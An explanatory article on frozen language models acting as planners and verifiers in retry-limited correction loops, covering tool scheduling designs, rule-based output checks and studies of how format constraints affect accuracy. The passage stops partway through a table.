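# Frozen language models as planners and verifiers: how retry-limited correction loops work and when they help

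## What are a frozen planner and a frozen verifier?

A frozen planner is a language model that decides, before a system makes a prediction, which outside programs the system should run. A frozen verifier is a language model that reads the prediction afterwards and accepts or rejects it. "Frozen" means that the system never changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns one text into another. Only the prompts and inputs differ from call to call. When the verifier rejects a prediction, the system tries again, up to a fixed number of times. The aim is to catch errors for far less money than it would take to train a better model. Experiments have found that this works in some settings but not in others, and the result depends a good deal on whether the check uses information that the first attempt lacked.

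### Tools and roles

A language model by itself only produces text. To find out where a parcel is, it has to write a tool call, a structured request that names a program and gives its arguments. Ordinary code then runs the program and pastes the result into the model's next prompt. Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025) write this sequence as x → a → y → o in *Adaptation of Agentic AI*, a survey of ways to improve such systems. The model receives a request x and produces a call a, the tool returns a result y, and the model uses x and y to produce a final output o.

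The planner is the model call that decides which tools to run, in what order and with which arguments. The predictor produces the output, and can be the same model, another model, or a trained specialist such as a statistical forecaster of delivery times. The verifier accepts or rejects that output. In *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, Pan, Saxon and colleagues (2023) divide correction in much the same way and compare it to medicine: the model that wrote the output is the patient, a critic diagnoses the problem, and a refiner treats it. The critic's feedback can be a yes or no, a score, or a written explanation.

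A verifier can also be plain code. In *Profile-Then-Reason* (2026), a design for tool-using agents, a set of rules checks the record of tool runs for failed steps and for empty or thin results. The rules do not interpret what the tools returned. Most runs of the system need only two model calls, one to plan and one to write the answer. A third is added if something needs repair.

At the other extreme, one model fills every role. *Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes HEART, a system that uses the small open model Qwen3-8B throughout, so its planner and verifier differ only in their prompts and inputs. The planner's prompt has it identify the task, then either ask the user for missing information or write an ordered list of tool steps. The verifier's prompt contains a tool result and four questions: whether the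 result meets the step's objective, whether the arguments fit what the user wanted, whether the tool ran without error, and whether the outcome respects limits such as access permissions. The step fails if the answer to any of them is no.

### What carries over from one call to the next

Because the weights stay put, every call starts from the same state. Whatever the system found out during one call reaches the next only if code copies it into the prompt. Jin and colleagues write this as an equation:

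C(t+1) = C(t) ∪ {φ}

Here C(t) is the context, which is all the text given to the planner at stage t, and φ is the verifier's written diagnosis of the step that failed. The planner then runs again on the user's original question and the context with φ added. The planner learns only through this added text, so deleting φ returns it to its starting state.

Other systems differ mainly in how much text they keep. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model writes a draft, comments on it and revises it under three different prompts, and each revision prompt contains every earlier draft with its comments. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) has the model write a short lesson after each failed trial and puts the lessons into the next trial's prompt, usually keeping only one to three because a model can take in only so much text at once. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses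 for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) applies the idea to puzzles that come with worked examples. When a candidate rule gets an example wrong, the next prompt for the same puzzle contains the example's input, the expected output and the rule's actual output.

### Why freeze the model, and what it costs

Developers often have to leave a model frozen because companies sell access to many of the strongest models through an API, an interface that takes in text and returns text without giving customers access to the weights. Pan and colleagues list this as one of the practical obstacles to correcting a model by training, and point out that correcting its output after it is generated requires neither training nor access to the weights.

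Another reason to freeze a model is that doing so may reduce the training data needed. Jiang and colleagues compare two systems that answer questions with a search engine. Search-R1 trains the whole answering model and used about 170,000 examples. s3 trains only a smaller search helper beside a frozen model, and reached comparable accuracy with 2,400 examples. Jiang and colleagues warn that this was not a controlled experiment because the systems differ in several other ways, so the ratio of about seventy to one is at best weak evidence that freezing the model saves data.

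A frozen model is also easy to replace. Jiang and colleagues argue that a developer can add or swap tools without retraining the model. Similarly, a system with no weights of its own can switch to a different model, though its prompts may need rewriting. *In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports such a swap in AgentFlow, a system with a planner, an executor that runs tools, a verifier and a generator that writes the final answer, all built on the seven-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B. Replacing the planner's model with the much larger GPT-4o, without any training, raised average accuracy by 5.8 percentage points.

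Jiang and colleagues note that good tools and prompts cannot take a system beyond what its frozen model can understand and use. Li and colleagues measured how much training the planner could improve one system, AgentFlow. With every part frozen, it averaged 38.5% over six benchmarks of search, general assistance and mathematics. They then trained only the planner by reinforcement learning, running it inside the live system and rewarding plans that ended in correct answers. This raised the average by 17.2 points. Training the planner to imitate recorded runs of GPT-4o instead lowered the average by 19.0 points from the frozen baseline, to about half its original level. These results are for one small model, so 17 points is not a general estimate of what freezing gives up.

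### The cycle

Put together, the parts make a loop of seven steps.

1. The planner reads the request and a description of the available tools, and writes a plan: which tools, in what order, with which arguments.
2. Ordinary code runs the tools and collects their results.
3. The predictor takes the request and the results and produces an output.
4. A format check tests the output by fixed rule: its structure, its types, whether numbers fall within their ranges, whether references point to something that exists.
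5. A semantic check judges whether the content is right, supported or relevant. Usually a model does this.
6. If the output passes both checks, the system accepts it. If it fails either, the system notes the reason and goes back, to step 3 for another prediction or to step 1 for another plan.
7. Code outside the model counts the retries. At the retry cap it ends the run and reports failure, or hands the case to a person.

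Few published systems follow this list exactly. HEART checks after every tool run instead of waiting for a final output, checks format and meaning in a single model call, and sends every failure back to the planner, up to a limit of three new plans. AgentFlow's verifier checks whether the latest result is valid and whether the system has gathered enough to answer, so a "no" may just mean that the system should continue. Self-Refine has no planner or tools and stops after at most four rounds.

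### A parcel

Suppose a shop asks on the evening of Monday 7 December 2026 when a customer's parcel will arrive. The system has three tools: `track_parcel`, `depot_schedule` and `weather`. It must answer in JSON, a text format with labelled fields that other programs can read. The fields are a date, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a reason.

The planner puts `track_parcel` first, since the other two tools need to know which depot has the parcel. The tracking record has the parcel arriving at the Leeds depot at 18:40 that evening, with no later scan. `depot_schedule` returns the next van to the customer's area: Wednesday at 07:00. `weather` returns rain and no warnings until Thursday. From all this the predictor produces:

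```
{
  "date": "8/12/26",
  "confidence": 0.8,
  "reason": "The parcel left the Leeds depot on Monday evening."
}
```

The format check rejects the answer because it gives the date as "8/12/26". Dates must be written in year, month, day order, since a British reader would take "8/12/26" to mean 8 December and an American would take it to mean 12 August. The system shows the predictor its own output and the error message, and the predictor returns the same answer with the date as `2026-12-08`.

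The second attempt is formatted correctly, but its answer is still wrong. The semantic check calls the frozen model with the output and the three tool results in its prompt. It finds that the results contradict the reason given: the parcel reached the depot on Monday evening, no scan shows it leaving, and no van goes before Wednesday. The system rejects the output and passes the objection on. The third attempt gives `2026-12-09`, a confidence of 0.7, and the reason that the parcel is in Leeds and the next van leaves on Wednesday morning. It passes both checks. The retry cap is two, so this is the last attempt allowed.

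Even if the verifier accepts a delivery plan, the parcel may not arrive, because the van may break down. A semantic check of this kind can establish that the tool results support the answer, but not that the answer is true.

### Where the correction gets its information

In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its work without outside information. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) requires that the same model write the first answer and correct it, using the same information both times. Correcting the date in response to the complaint is not intrinsic, because that complaint came from code. The complaint about the reason is less clear-cut. The tool results came from outside, but the predictor already had them, so when the same frozen model reads them again, the correction adds no new information and is intrinsic. If the verifier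 had called `track_parcel` a second time and found a fresh scan, the correction would have used outside information.

The distinction matters when interpreting experiments. If a predictor guesses a parcel's delivery date without tracking data and a verifier then looks the parcel up, the loop will greatly improve the answers, but the experiment will show only that tracking data helps. Kamoi and colleagues call such set-ups unfair because the first attempt could have used the same source. They also set aside experiments that use the correct answers, which they consider unrealistic. In one such test by Shinn and colleagues, the system learned after each trial whether its answer matched the answer key, which a shop predicting a delivery date would not have.

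The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) uses programming to illustrate the usual argument for outside checks. Running the code gives feedback that is more closely tied to the program's behavior than a model's free-form criticism is, although incomplete tests provide only partial evidence.

In a repair, the predictor receives its rejected output and usually the reason for the rejection, as in the parcel example. In resampling, it receives only the original prompt again. Resampling is useful only if the output can vary. A frozen model that always picks the most probable next word will repeat its mistake when given the same prompt, so systems that resample choose words partly at random. Kamoi and colleagues don't count sampling several answers and choosing among them as self-correction, because such methods revise nothing and rely on the model getting the answer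 right reasonably often. But every repair is also another attempt, so when a loop improves its outputs, the gain may come from the feedback or merely from the extra attempts.

Replanning restarts from an earlier step than either. If `track_parcel` had returned nothing because the planner gave it the wrong parcel number, rewording the prediction would not have helped, and the system would have needed a new tool plan.

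### Origins

ReAct, which Yao and colleagues published in 2022, prompted a model to write out its intermediate thoughts while choosing actions such as searches. Self-Refine and Reflexion followed in March 2023. Self-Refine relied on the model's own comments, while Reflexion also used signals from games, code interpreters and answer keys. CRITIC, by Gou and colleagues, based its corrections on a code interpreter and web search. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued that language models could neither plan nor check plans on their own, and proposed pairing them with a bank of outside critics. The model guesses a plan, which is accepted only when every critic responsible for correctness has passed it; other language models may comment on style. Their evidence came from models of the GPT-4 generation and does not settle what the models of 2026 can do, but the proposed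 division of labour does not depend on that evidence. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats Self-Refine and Reflexion as early results in a wider field, which covers any agent that uses verbal feedback to improve its behaviour, including agents whose weights change.

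## How does the model schedule tool calls before a prediction?

The planner writes its schedule as a numbered list of tool calls that ordinary code can read. The numbers let a later call use the result of an earlier one. The developer's main choice is whether the planner writes the whole list before it receives any results, or writes only the next call each time.

### What the planner receives

A planner's prompt contains the task, a description of each tool and, usually, a few solved examples. *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2023) describes a system, LLMCompiler, for which developers must define each tool and its arguments and may also supply example plans. LLMCompiler adds fixed rules to the prompt. The planner must give each call its own number, higher than the last, and use only the listed tools. Each argument must be a fixed value or the output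 of an earlier call. The planner should also arrange the calls so that as many as possible can run at once.

A longer tool list can make the plans worse. In *ReWOO*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) gave a system running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 two tools, then added more one by one. Accuracy tended to fall. They examined 20 questions that the system got right with two tools and wrong with seven, and found that it had misused a tool in 17 of them, for instance by looking for a celebrity on the business review site Yelp. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but designers still limit how much the planner reads about each tool. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) describes a planner that can call on hundreds of specialist agents. It first reads a short summary of every agent, then the full descriptions of only the ones it picks.

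### What the planner returns

For the parcel, a plan in roughly LLMCompiler's notation might look like this:

```
$1 = track_parcel(number="PX4471")
$2 = depot_schedule(depot=$1.depot, area="HG1")
$3 = weather(place=$1.depot, days=3)
$4 = finish()
```

The planner writes this before call 1 has returned Leeds as the parcel's depot, so it uses the placeholder `$1.depot`, which code later replaces with the depot name from call 1's result. ReWOO, Xu and colleagues' system, uses `#E1`, `#E2` and so on for the same purpose, and its planner also writes a sentence about the aim of each call. The last line, `finish`, passes the results on for the final answer. LLMCompiler's planner also writes `finish` when the rest of the plan depends on results that aren't available yet. A model call then takes those results and returns either an answer or a request for a new plan.

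The placeholders turn the list into a graph, with an arrow from each call to every call that uses its result. A call has to wait for all the calls with arrows pointing to it. Because a call may refer only to earlier calls, the arrows can never form a circle, which makes the graph a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. In the parcel plan, arrows run from call 1 to calls 2 and 3. No arrow joins calls 2 and 3, so the van timetable and weather forecast calls can run at the same time once call 1 has returned the tracking result.

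*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) describes the shape of a plan with two numbers. Depth, d, is the number of calls on the longest chain of dependent calls. Breadth, b, is the total number of calls, |V|, divided by d. If we leave out `finish`, the parcel plan has three calls and a longest chain of two, so its depth is 2 and its breadth is 1.5.

A plan can choose every tool well and still fail because of a wrong placeholder. In about 340 runs on questions that mixed searches with arithmetic, Kim and colleagues found 36 failures, 3 of which occurred because LLMCompiler's planner passed a call the wrong number. Most failures came from the tools themselves, such as a mathematics tool that mishandled units. Fixed rules can catch a reference to a call that does not exist, but they may miss a reference to the wrong call.

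### Running the plan

A short program can run the whole plan. LLMCompiler's program replaces the placeholders with real values and starts each call as soon as the results it needs have arrived, without calling the model. Suppose the tracking call takes two seconds, the timetable call takes one second and the weather call takes three. Running them in sequence takes six seconds, while running the last two in parallel reduces the total to five.

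Kim and colleagues give a formula for the time saved when N calls are independent of one another. Let Pᵢ be the time the model takes to write call i, and Eᵢ the time the tool takes to run it.

One step at a time: T = Σ(Pᵢ + Eᵢ)

Plan first, then run in parallel: T = ΣPᵢ + max Eᵢ

When a task needs N independent tool calls, planning them first can be up to N times as fast as working step by step, if the tools are slow and the model is fast. If the model takes up most of the time, planning first saves almost none. In a film-recommendation test with eight independent searches, LLMCompiler was 3.7 times as fast as a step-by-step agent, well below the limit of eight. Writing the plan and the final answer took 3.5 of its 5.5 seconds, and the slowest search took nearly twice as long as the average one.

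### One step at a time, or everything first

In *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), the early form of step-by-step planning, a frozen model, Google's PaLM-540B, writes a thought and a single action, then reads the result before writing the next thought and action. Such loops are still common, and *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) counted them in 42 of 70 open-source agent projects. ReWOO and LLMCompiler, both from 2023, instead plan the tool calls before running any of them. ReWOO's planner writes the complete plan, the tools run, and a second model call writes the answer. LLMCompiler can also run tools in parallel and make a new plan.

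The number of model calls for a five-tool task differs a good deal between methods. The table also includes Profile-Then-Reason (PTR) and leaves out tools that are themselves language models.

| Design | Model calls if all goes well | What adds more |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 6 (one per tool, one to answer) | One for every further tool call |
| ReWOO | 2 (plan, answer) | Nothing; the plan is final |
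| LLMCompiler | 2 (plan, answer) | Two for each new plan |
| PTR | 2 (plan, answer) | One for a repair |

Many step-by-step agents can now request several independent tool calls at once, which narrows the gap. In the parcel example, such an agent would need three model calls instead of four: one to track the parcel, one to request both the timetable and the forecast, and one to answer.

The number of calls matters because each new call has to include the earlier text again. Xu and colleagues work out the cost in tokens, the fragments of words in which models read text and companies bill for it. Let B be the length of the basic prompt (instructions, tool descriptions, examples and question), and Hⱼ the length of the thought, tool call and result at step j. An agent that makes k model calls reads

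kB + Σ (k − j)Hⱼ tokens, summed over j = 1 to k − 1,

because the result of the first step comes back in every later prompt. A system that plans first reads B once, and then a shorter prompt with all the results in it. With invented but plausible figures of 2,000 tokens for B and 300 for each step, the five-tool task costs the ReAct agent 6 × 2,000 + 15 × 300 = 16,500 input tokens. If the instructions and question for the final call come to 500 tokens, planning first costs 2,000 + 500 + 5 × 300 = 4,000. Many companies now charge less for text that repeats from one prompt to the next, so the difference in money is smaller than this.

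The measured reduction in tokens was about as large as expected from the formula. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia article, Xu and colleagues found that ReWOO used 1,986 tokens per question with 42.4% accuracy, while ReAct used 9,795 with 40.8% accuracy. Across six public benchmarks, ReWOO used 64% fewer tokens than ReAct on average, and its accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher.

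### When a tool returns something unexpected

Suppose `track_parcel` reports that another courier has taken over the parcel, and gives no depot. A ReAct agent reads this before choosing its next call, so it can skip the timetable lookup and look for the other courier. ReWOO can't change its plan at this point, so it sends a blank depot to the next two tools, and the final model call has to work with whatever they return. LLMCompiler can replan after reading the results, but by then it has already made two useless calls.

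The models of 2022 and 2023 often failed to adapt to surprises, even when run as step-by-step agents, which should cope with them best. Yao and colleagues traced 23% of the ReAct failures they examined to searches that returned nothing useful, after which the model had trouble finding another approach. Another common failure was repeating the same thought and action. Kim and colleagues saw the same repetition with the open model LLaMA-2 70B. On HotpotQA questions that called for two searches, ReAct made more than four in about 10% of runs, and fewer than one in ten of those runs ended in a correct answer. LLMCompiler got about half of the same questions right. Trying a third search under a different name helped ReAct in less than 3% of all cases. ReAct also tended to stop too soon. In the film test with GPT-3.5, it answered before looking up all eight films in about 85% of runs.

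Xu and colleagues also made every tool return "No evidence found." ReAct's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 40.8% to zero, and ReWOO's fell from 42.4% to 13.2%. ReAct tended to switch back and forth between broken tools until it reached its length limit, while ReWOO's final call still wrote an answer, presumably from what the model already knew. ReWOO's higher score is not evidence that it recovers from failure, since it had no means of changing its plan.

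A typical error when planning first is to rely on a result that the tool doesn't return. For example, ReWOO would plan to fetch a person's Wikipedia entry and extract their age from it, but the retrieved text sometimes didn't give an age, a failure that code would not detect.

### Profile-Then-Reason

PTR, the design in *Profile-Then-Reason*, tries to keep compute low, as a complete plan does, while leaving some room for surprises. Its first model call produces a list of tools, a confidence level for the plan, the plan's assumptions and possible points of failure, and branch rules for code to apply later. For the parcel, a branch rule might be to request three days of van times instead of one if the last scan is more than a day old. Code then checks that every tool exists and that the arguments fit, and can send a malformed plan back once.

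Before any call runs, code computes a risk score as a weighted average of five ratings between 0 and 1, covering factors such as the data format, the planning and the record of earlier runs. If the risk is low, the plan runs exactly as written. If it is higher, the branch rules apply. Code then works through the calls in order without involving the model. It fills in the placeholders, applies any branch rule whose condition holds, and retries a failed call with different arguments if it has a rule for that error.

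Next, a rule-based check gives the run a trust score, which starts at 1 and loses a fixed amount for each sign of trouble:

κ = max{0, 1 − a₁·(failed calls) − a₂·(empty results) − a₃·(thin results) − a₄·(branch rules used) − a₅·(other warning signs)}

The developer sets the penalties a₁ to a₅ and a threshold. Suppose the score starts at 1, a failed call subtracts 0.4, an empty result subtracts 0.3, and the threshold is 0.5. A run with one of each scores 0.3, which is below the threshold and triggers a repair. The score does not drop if a call returns a complete, well-formed tracking record for the wrong parcel.

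In a repair, the model receives the task, the old plan, the record of the run and the list of problems, and writes a changed plan. It may not write an answer yet. Code runs the new plan and scores it again. If the score is still too low, PTR goes on to the last model call without trying a second repair. This last call writes the answer from the stored results and must pass on any warnings. The paper's stated maximum of three model calls does not count the extra call for a malformed plan.

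*Profile-Then-Reason* compares PTR with a ReAct agent that could take up to eight steps. Both had two tools, Wikipedia search and Wikipedia lookup. The test used 50 questions from each of six benchmarks and four models (GPT-4o-Mini, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6). PTR scored higher in 16 of the 24 combinations. On average it led by 29 points on NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into Google, by 27 on the trivia questions of TriviaQA, by 13 on school arithmetic and by 7 on yes-or-no questions that take several facts to answer. It trailed by 12 points on algebra problems and by 13 on HotpotQA. The PTR runs cost $6.29 in total, compared with $7.12 for ReAct.

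The two largest leads are doubtful because the ReAct agent did so badly. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it answered none of the 50 NQ-Open questions correctly and only 52% of the TriviaQA ones. Xu and colleagues reported 64% on TriviaQA, also by exact match, for GPT-3.5 without tools. The paper attributes the low scores to ReAct repeatedly rewording its searches. But since a far newer model scored zero, it seems at least as likely that the set-up was faulty or that exact-match scoring rejected correct answers because of their form. The arithmetic and algebra results also have little bearing on scheduling, since Wikipedia doesn't help much with calculation. The paper warns that with 50 questions and a single run per combination, gaps of less than about ten points may be chance.

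PTR's loss to ReAct on HotpotQA is easier to believe. To find out which university the director of *Inception* attended, a system must first find the director. A placeholder can carry the name from the first search to the second, but it can't reword the first search if it returns the wrong page, and PTR's single repair starts only if the record of the run looks bad enough. ReAct scored higher with three of the four models, but neither design did well. The best ReAct score was 36% and the best PTR score was 12%.

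### The planning-horizon study

Otani and colleagues ran a larger and better-controlled comparison between a "full-horizon" planner, which plans every call first, and a "single-step" planner, which plans one call at a time. Both used the same models, tools and examples, and their prompts were nearly identical apart from the instruction to produce either the entire plan or one action at a time. The full-horizon planner replanned only when a call failed, which for the database tools meant returning no valid result. It could replan up to eight times, and either planner could make at most 30 tool calls per question.

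The test covered about 3,000 questions, with three runs of each configuration. Two-thirds of the questions needed a chain of queries to a large database of facts, such as Wikidata. The rest came from HotpotQA, with up to five questions joined into one task. The table gives the single-step planner's lead in accuracy in percentage points, so a negative number means planning everything first was more accurate. The last column gives the single-step planner's input tokens as a multiple of those used when planning everything first.

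| Dataset | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-235B | Gemini-3-Flash | Input tokens, single-step ÷ full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro | +0.2 | +1.1 | +1.4 | −3.8 | 2.7–4.7 |
| GrailQA | +0.1 | −2.3 | +1.7 | −15.4 | 1.6–3.6 |
| WebQSP | −2.2 | −1.2 | +0.4 | −1.6 | 3.1–3.7 |
| GraphQ | +0.5 | −0.2 | −2.6 | −17.2 | 1.3–3.5 |
| HotpotQA | +3.2 | −1.2 | +9.8 | −2.6 | 1.4–1.9 |

On the four database sets, most of the differences are small, and the full-horizon planner uses far fewer tokens. With GPT-4.1-mini on KQA Pro, where every prompt has to describe 27 tools, it used about 44,000 input tokens per question, compared with about 119,000 for the single-step planner. The full-horizon planner produced more output tokens with every model except GPT-5-mini, but the output was tiny compared with the input.

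Gemini-3-Flash has the two biggest gaps, which seem to come from the familiar problem of repeated calls. As a single-step planner, it repeated an identical call at least once in 29% of GrailQA questions and 36% of GraphQ questions. As a full-horizon planner, it did so in 2% of GrailQA questions and no GraphQ questions. Otani and colleagues suggest that having to write out the whole remaining plan pushes a model to change its approach instead of repeating the call. That may be right, but a line of code that blocks identical calls might also close some of the gap.

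Across all five datasets, single-step planning has no consistent advantage, as the paper concludes. HotpotQA is again the exception. There, the paper's statistics, which adjust for the depth and breadth of the plans, show a significant single-step advantage for GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3. Planning first still trailed by much less there than PTR had. One likely reason is that the search tool returned either a short answer, which is easy to use in the next call, or an error. Another is that planning first had eight chances to replan, while PTR had one.

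Both planners also saw ten solved examples similar to the question. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) argues that ReAct's success in AlfWorld, a text game set in a house, came from examples like these rather than from alternating thought and action. So the near-tie on the database questions may not hold for a task where the developer has no good examples.

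### Which tasks suit a schedule fixed in advance

A fixed schedule works when the planner can tell beforehand which calls it needs and which results each one depends on, and when code can detect a failed call by its error or empty result. Database questions with well-documented tools meet both conditions, but AlfWorld tasks meet neither. One AlfWorld task is to put a vase in a safe, in a room with about two dozen drawers, shelves and cabinets. Xu and colleagues point out that a planner that can't look around first would have to plan a search of every one.

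The savings also depend on the size of the task. *KAIJU* (2026) timed a graph planner against a ReAct agent that could make parallel calls. ReAct was slightly faster on simple queries (3.6 seconds versus 3.9) because it had no plan to write. The graph planner was faster on complex ones, and finished all ten queries in a computational set, while ReAct ran out of room on two. Extra planning steps can cancel the savings. In *MCP-Cosmos* (2026), plain ReAct used about 99,000 tokens per task, while planners that also asked a general language model to predict the results of their calls used 106,000 to 124,000. In *Prefix Executability* (2026), having a model check and revise the plan before it ran changed total token use by only −3% to +12%, depending on the model.

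Some designs combine the two approaches. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a hybrid that plans the main stages first and works step by step within each of them. The company system with hundreds of agents plans its whole graph in advance, but a model reads every response and decides whether to continue, retry or change the plan. This catches unexpected results that an error code would miss, but it again needs a model call for every step, so the main remaining advantage of planning ahead is that steps can run in parallel.

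Planning first suits the parcel example because it needs few tools, their order is clear, and code can easily detect a missing depot. The example may even be too simple to need a planner, since a programmer can write the four lines once if every customer asks the same question.

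## Which errors can fixed rules catch?

A fixed rule can catch any error that a programmer can describe in advance and that code can detect from the data it has, such as broken JSON, missing fields and impossible dates. With more work, rules can also catch breaches of company policy, such as cancelling a flight booking after the passenger has flown. Rules take almost no compute and return the same result for the same input. But they let through wrong answers that are correctly formatted, and several studies from 2026 measured how often that happens.

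### From shallow checks to deep ones

The deeper a check goes, the more information the code needs, and somebody has to supply it.

| Check | A parcel error it catches | What the code needs |
|---|---|---|
| The output parses | A missing closing bracket | A JSON parser |
| Fields and types | No `confidence` field, or "high" instead of a number | A schema, which lists the fields and their types |
| Ranges | A confidence of 7 | The limits |
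| References | A depot that no tool result mentions | The record of the tool results |
| Preconditions | A timetable request before tracking has returned a depot | The state of the run so far |
| Domain constraints | A delivery date before the next van leaves | A rule about how deliveries work |

Code usually runs the checks in roughly this order, because it can't compare a date with a van timetable until it can read the date. The scoring program in *Prefix Executability* checks an agent's tool calls in a similar way and stops at the first failure. One example in the paper shows why checking types is not enough. An agent trying to delete a contact passes the person's phone number where the tool expects the contact's stored identifier. Both are strings of text, so the types match, but no contact has that identifier, so the tool rejects the call.

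For the parcel answer, a developer might write four rules:

1. The output is valid JSON with exactly three fields: `date`, `confidence` and `reason`.
2. `date` is a real date in year, month, day order, and `confidence` is a number from 0 to 1.
3. `reason` names the depot in the latest tracking record.
4. `date` is no earlier than the next van in `depot_schedule`.

The fourth rule would have rejected 8 December, an error that took a model call to find in the earlier example. This output passes all four:

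```
{
  "date": "2026-12-11",
  "confidence": 0.9,
  "reason": "The parcel is in Leeds and snow has stopped the vans until Friday."
}
```

It is still wrong, because a van leaves on Wednesday and the forecast shows rain with no warnings until Thursday. A fifth rule could look for the word "snow" in the reason and compare it with the forecast, but it would miss "icy roads". Rules can check more when less of the output is free text, so the developer would do better to replace the free text with a short list of codes and allow `bad_weather` only when the forecast contains a warning.

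### Blocking an error or retrying after it

A language model writes one token at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. Constrained decoding, or masking, sets the probability of any token that would break the schema to zero. It then scales up the others so that they add up to one again:

p′(token) = p(token) / Z for allowed tokens, and 0 for all others

Z is the total probability the model assigned to the allowed tokens. Suppose the model has just written `"confidence": ` and assigns 0.5 to the token `0`, 0.1 to `1`, and 0.4 to a quotation mark, which would begin a string such as "high". The schema requires a number, so masking removes the quotation mark. Z is then 0.6, and dividing by Z raises the probability of `0` from 0.5 to 0.83.

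The alternative to masking is to let the model write freely, check the result, and return an error message if it fails. Each retry requires another model call and may also fail. But retrying works with any model and any rule that code can test, while masking needs support from whoever runs the model. Masking also prevents mainly the errors in the first three rows of the table. *Prefix Executability* notes that it can prevent a malformed argument, but that a further check is needed to tell whether an object exists or a precondition holds.

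Masking can also hide a model's uncertainty. A model that would have written "unknown" for the confidence has to write a number instead, and the output doesn't show that the number is a guess. Many pipelines could sensibly use both methods, with masking for the format and retries for the deeper rules. None of the studies below compares the two on the same task, so it is unclear which gives better answers.

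### Do strict formats make answers worse?

Format constraints can make answers less accurate, especially with smaller models and long schemas, but masking seems to cause less of the loss than the request for a format does. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, measured the two effects separately by giving six open-weight models (which anyone can download) questions in mathematics, science and logic. The models answered 61.5% correctly in free text and 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format such as JSON or XML. Adding masking lowered accuracy to 55.7% but raised the share of outputs in the correct format from 55.7% to 92.2%. Lee and colleagues tried to credit right answers even in broken formats, so the accuracy figures leave out the main benefit of masking, which is output that other programs can read.

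Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, lost little or no accuracy when asked to answer in a particular format, and sometimes improved. But when masking forced GPT-5.4-nano to write XML, its accuracy on competition mathematics fell by 59 points. The model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of calculating.

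Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give a short proof that masking an answer should do no harm. Keep the prompt and the model's written reasoning the same, and let Y* be the right answer, made up of T tokens. If the schema allows Y*, then

P(Y* with masking) = P(Y* without masking) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Here each Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens at one step in generating Y*. No Z can exceed 1, so the division never lowers the probability of the right answer. The proof doesn't cover a model that has to reason inside the JSON fields, because masking can then change the reasoning as well. The proof also counts a right answer in the wrong format as wrong.

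In tests on open models, Nguyen and colleagues found that masking matched or beat free generation when both used the same prompt and expected format. The most consistent gains, of up to 17.4%, came from limiting the answer itself. In one puzzle, the model had to join the last letters of four names, and the mask restricted answers to exactly four letters, a tighter limit than most practical tasks allow.

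A result in Ray (2026), *The Constraint Tax*, is hard to reconcile with the proof. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, turned 200 requests into calendar bookings. When the prompt asked for JSON and masking was off, every booking had a valid format and 91.5% were right. With masking on, the format was still always valid, but only 48.0% were right. In nearly all the failures, the duration was the only mistake, as when the model booked a 30-minute meeting for 180 minutes. Masking can't have this effect if it removes only tokens that the model wouldn't have written. So something else probably changed between the two runs, perhaps the prompt, or the order or spacing of the fields. Whatever the cause, a developer who turns masking on should retest the answers as well as the format.

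In Ray's larger test, on five kinds of simple task, the measured effect of masking depended heavily on which correct answers were counted. With masking, the accuracy of three small models fell from 19.7% to 11.0% when all correct answers counted, but only from 12.0% to 11.0% when answers also had to be in a usable format.

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that formatting requirements hurt performance when a task is already near the limit of a model's ability. On 100 hard mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without JSON, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5% with JSON. Lee and colleagues found no such loss for Haiku on competition mathematics, most likely because of a difference in schema. Fan's schema was 1,774 characters long and required the known values, the approach and a check of each step, so many of Haiku's answers hit the length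 limit. But GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even with a length limit four times as high. When asked only for valid JSON, with no schema, it lost 9 points, which could be due to chance.

Stronger models may also lose accuracy. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, although the difference was only seven answers. Fan also cites an analysis by Yuan and colleagues that found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

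The studies agree much more on the remedy, which is to let the model reason in plain text and then put the answer into the required format. When Lee and colleagues used a second call to format the answer, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in two, using roughly twice the tokens. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar gain from having the model write a free draft before masking. On school arithmetic, the share of a one-billion-parameter model's answers that were both right and valid rose from 15.2% to 39.0%. Models that reason at length before answering already do something similar, and in Lee and colleagues' tests such reasoning removed most of the loss on mathematics and science.

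### Compliance and correctness

*DSPy Assertions* (Singhvi, Shetty and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system for adding rules to language-model programs. A developer writes each rule as a condition with an error message, and the program gets a limited number of attempts to repair an output that fails it. Using GPT-3.5 and 500 test examples per task, the paper measured both compliance, which is whether an output obeys the rules, and correctness, which is whether it accomplishes the task. It called these "intrinsic quality" and "extrinsic quality".

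| Task and measure | Without rules | With rules and retries |
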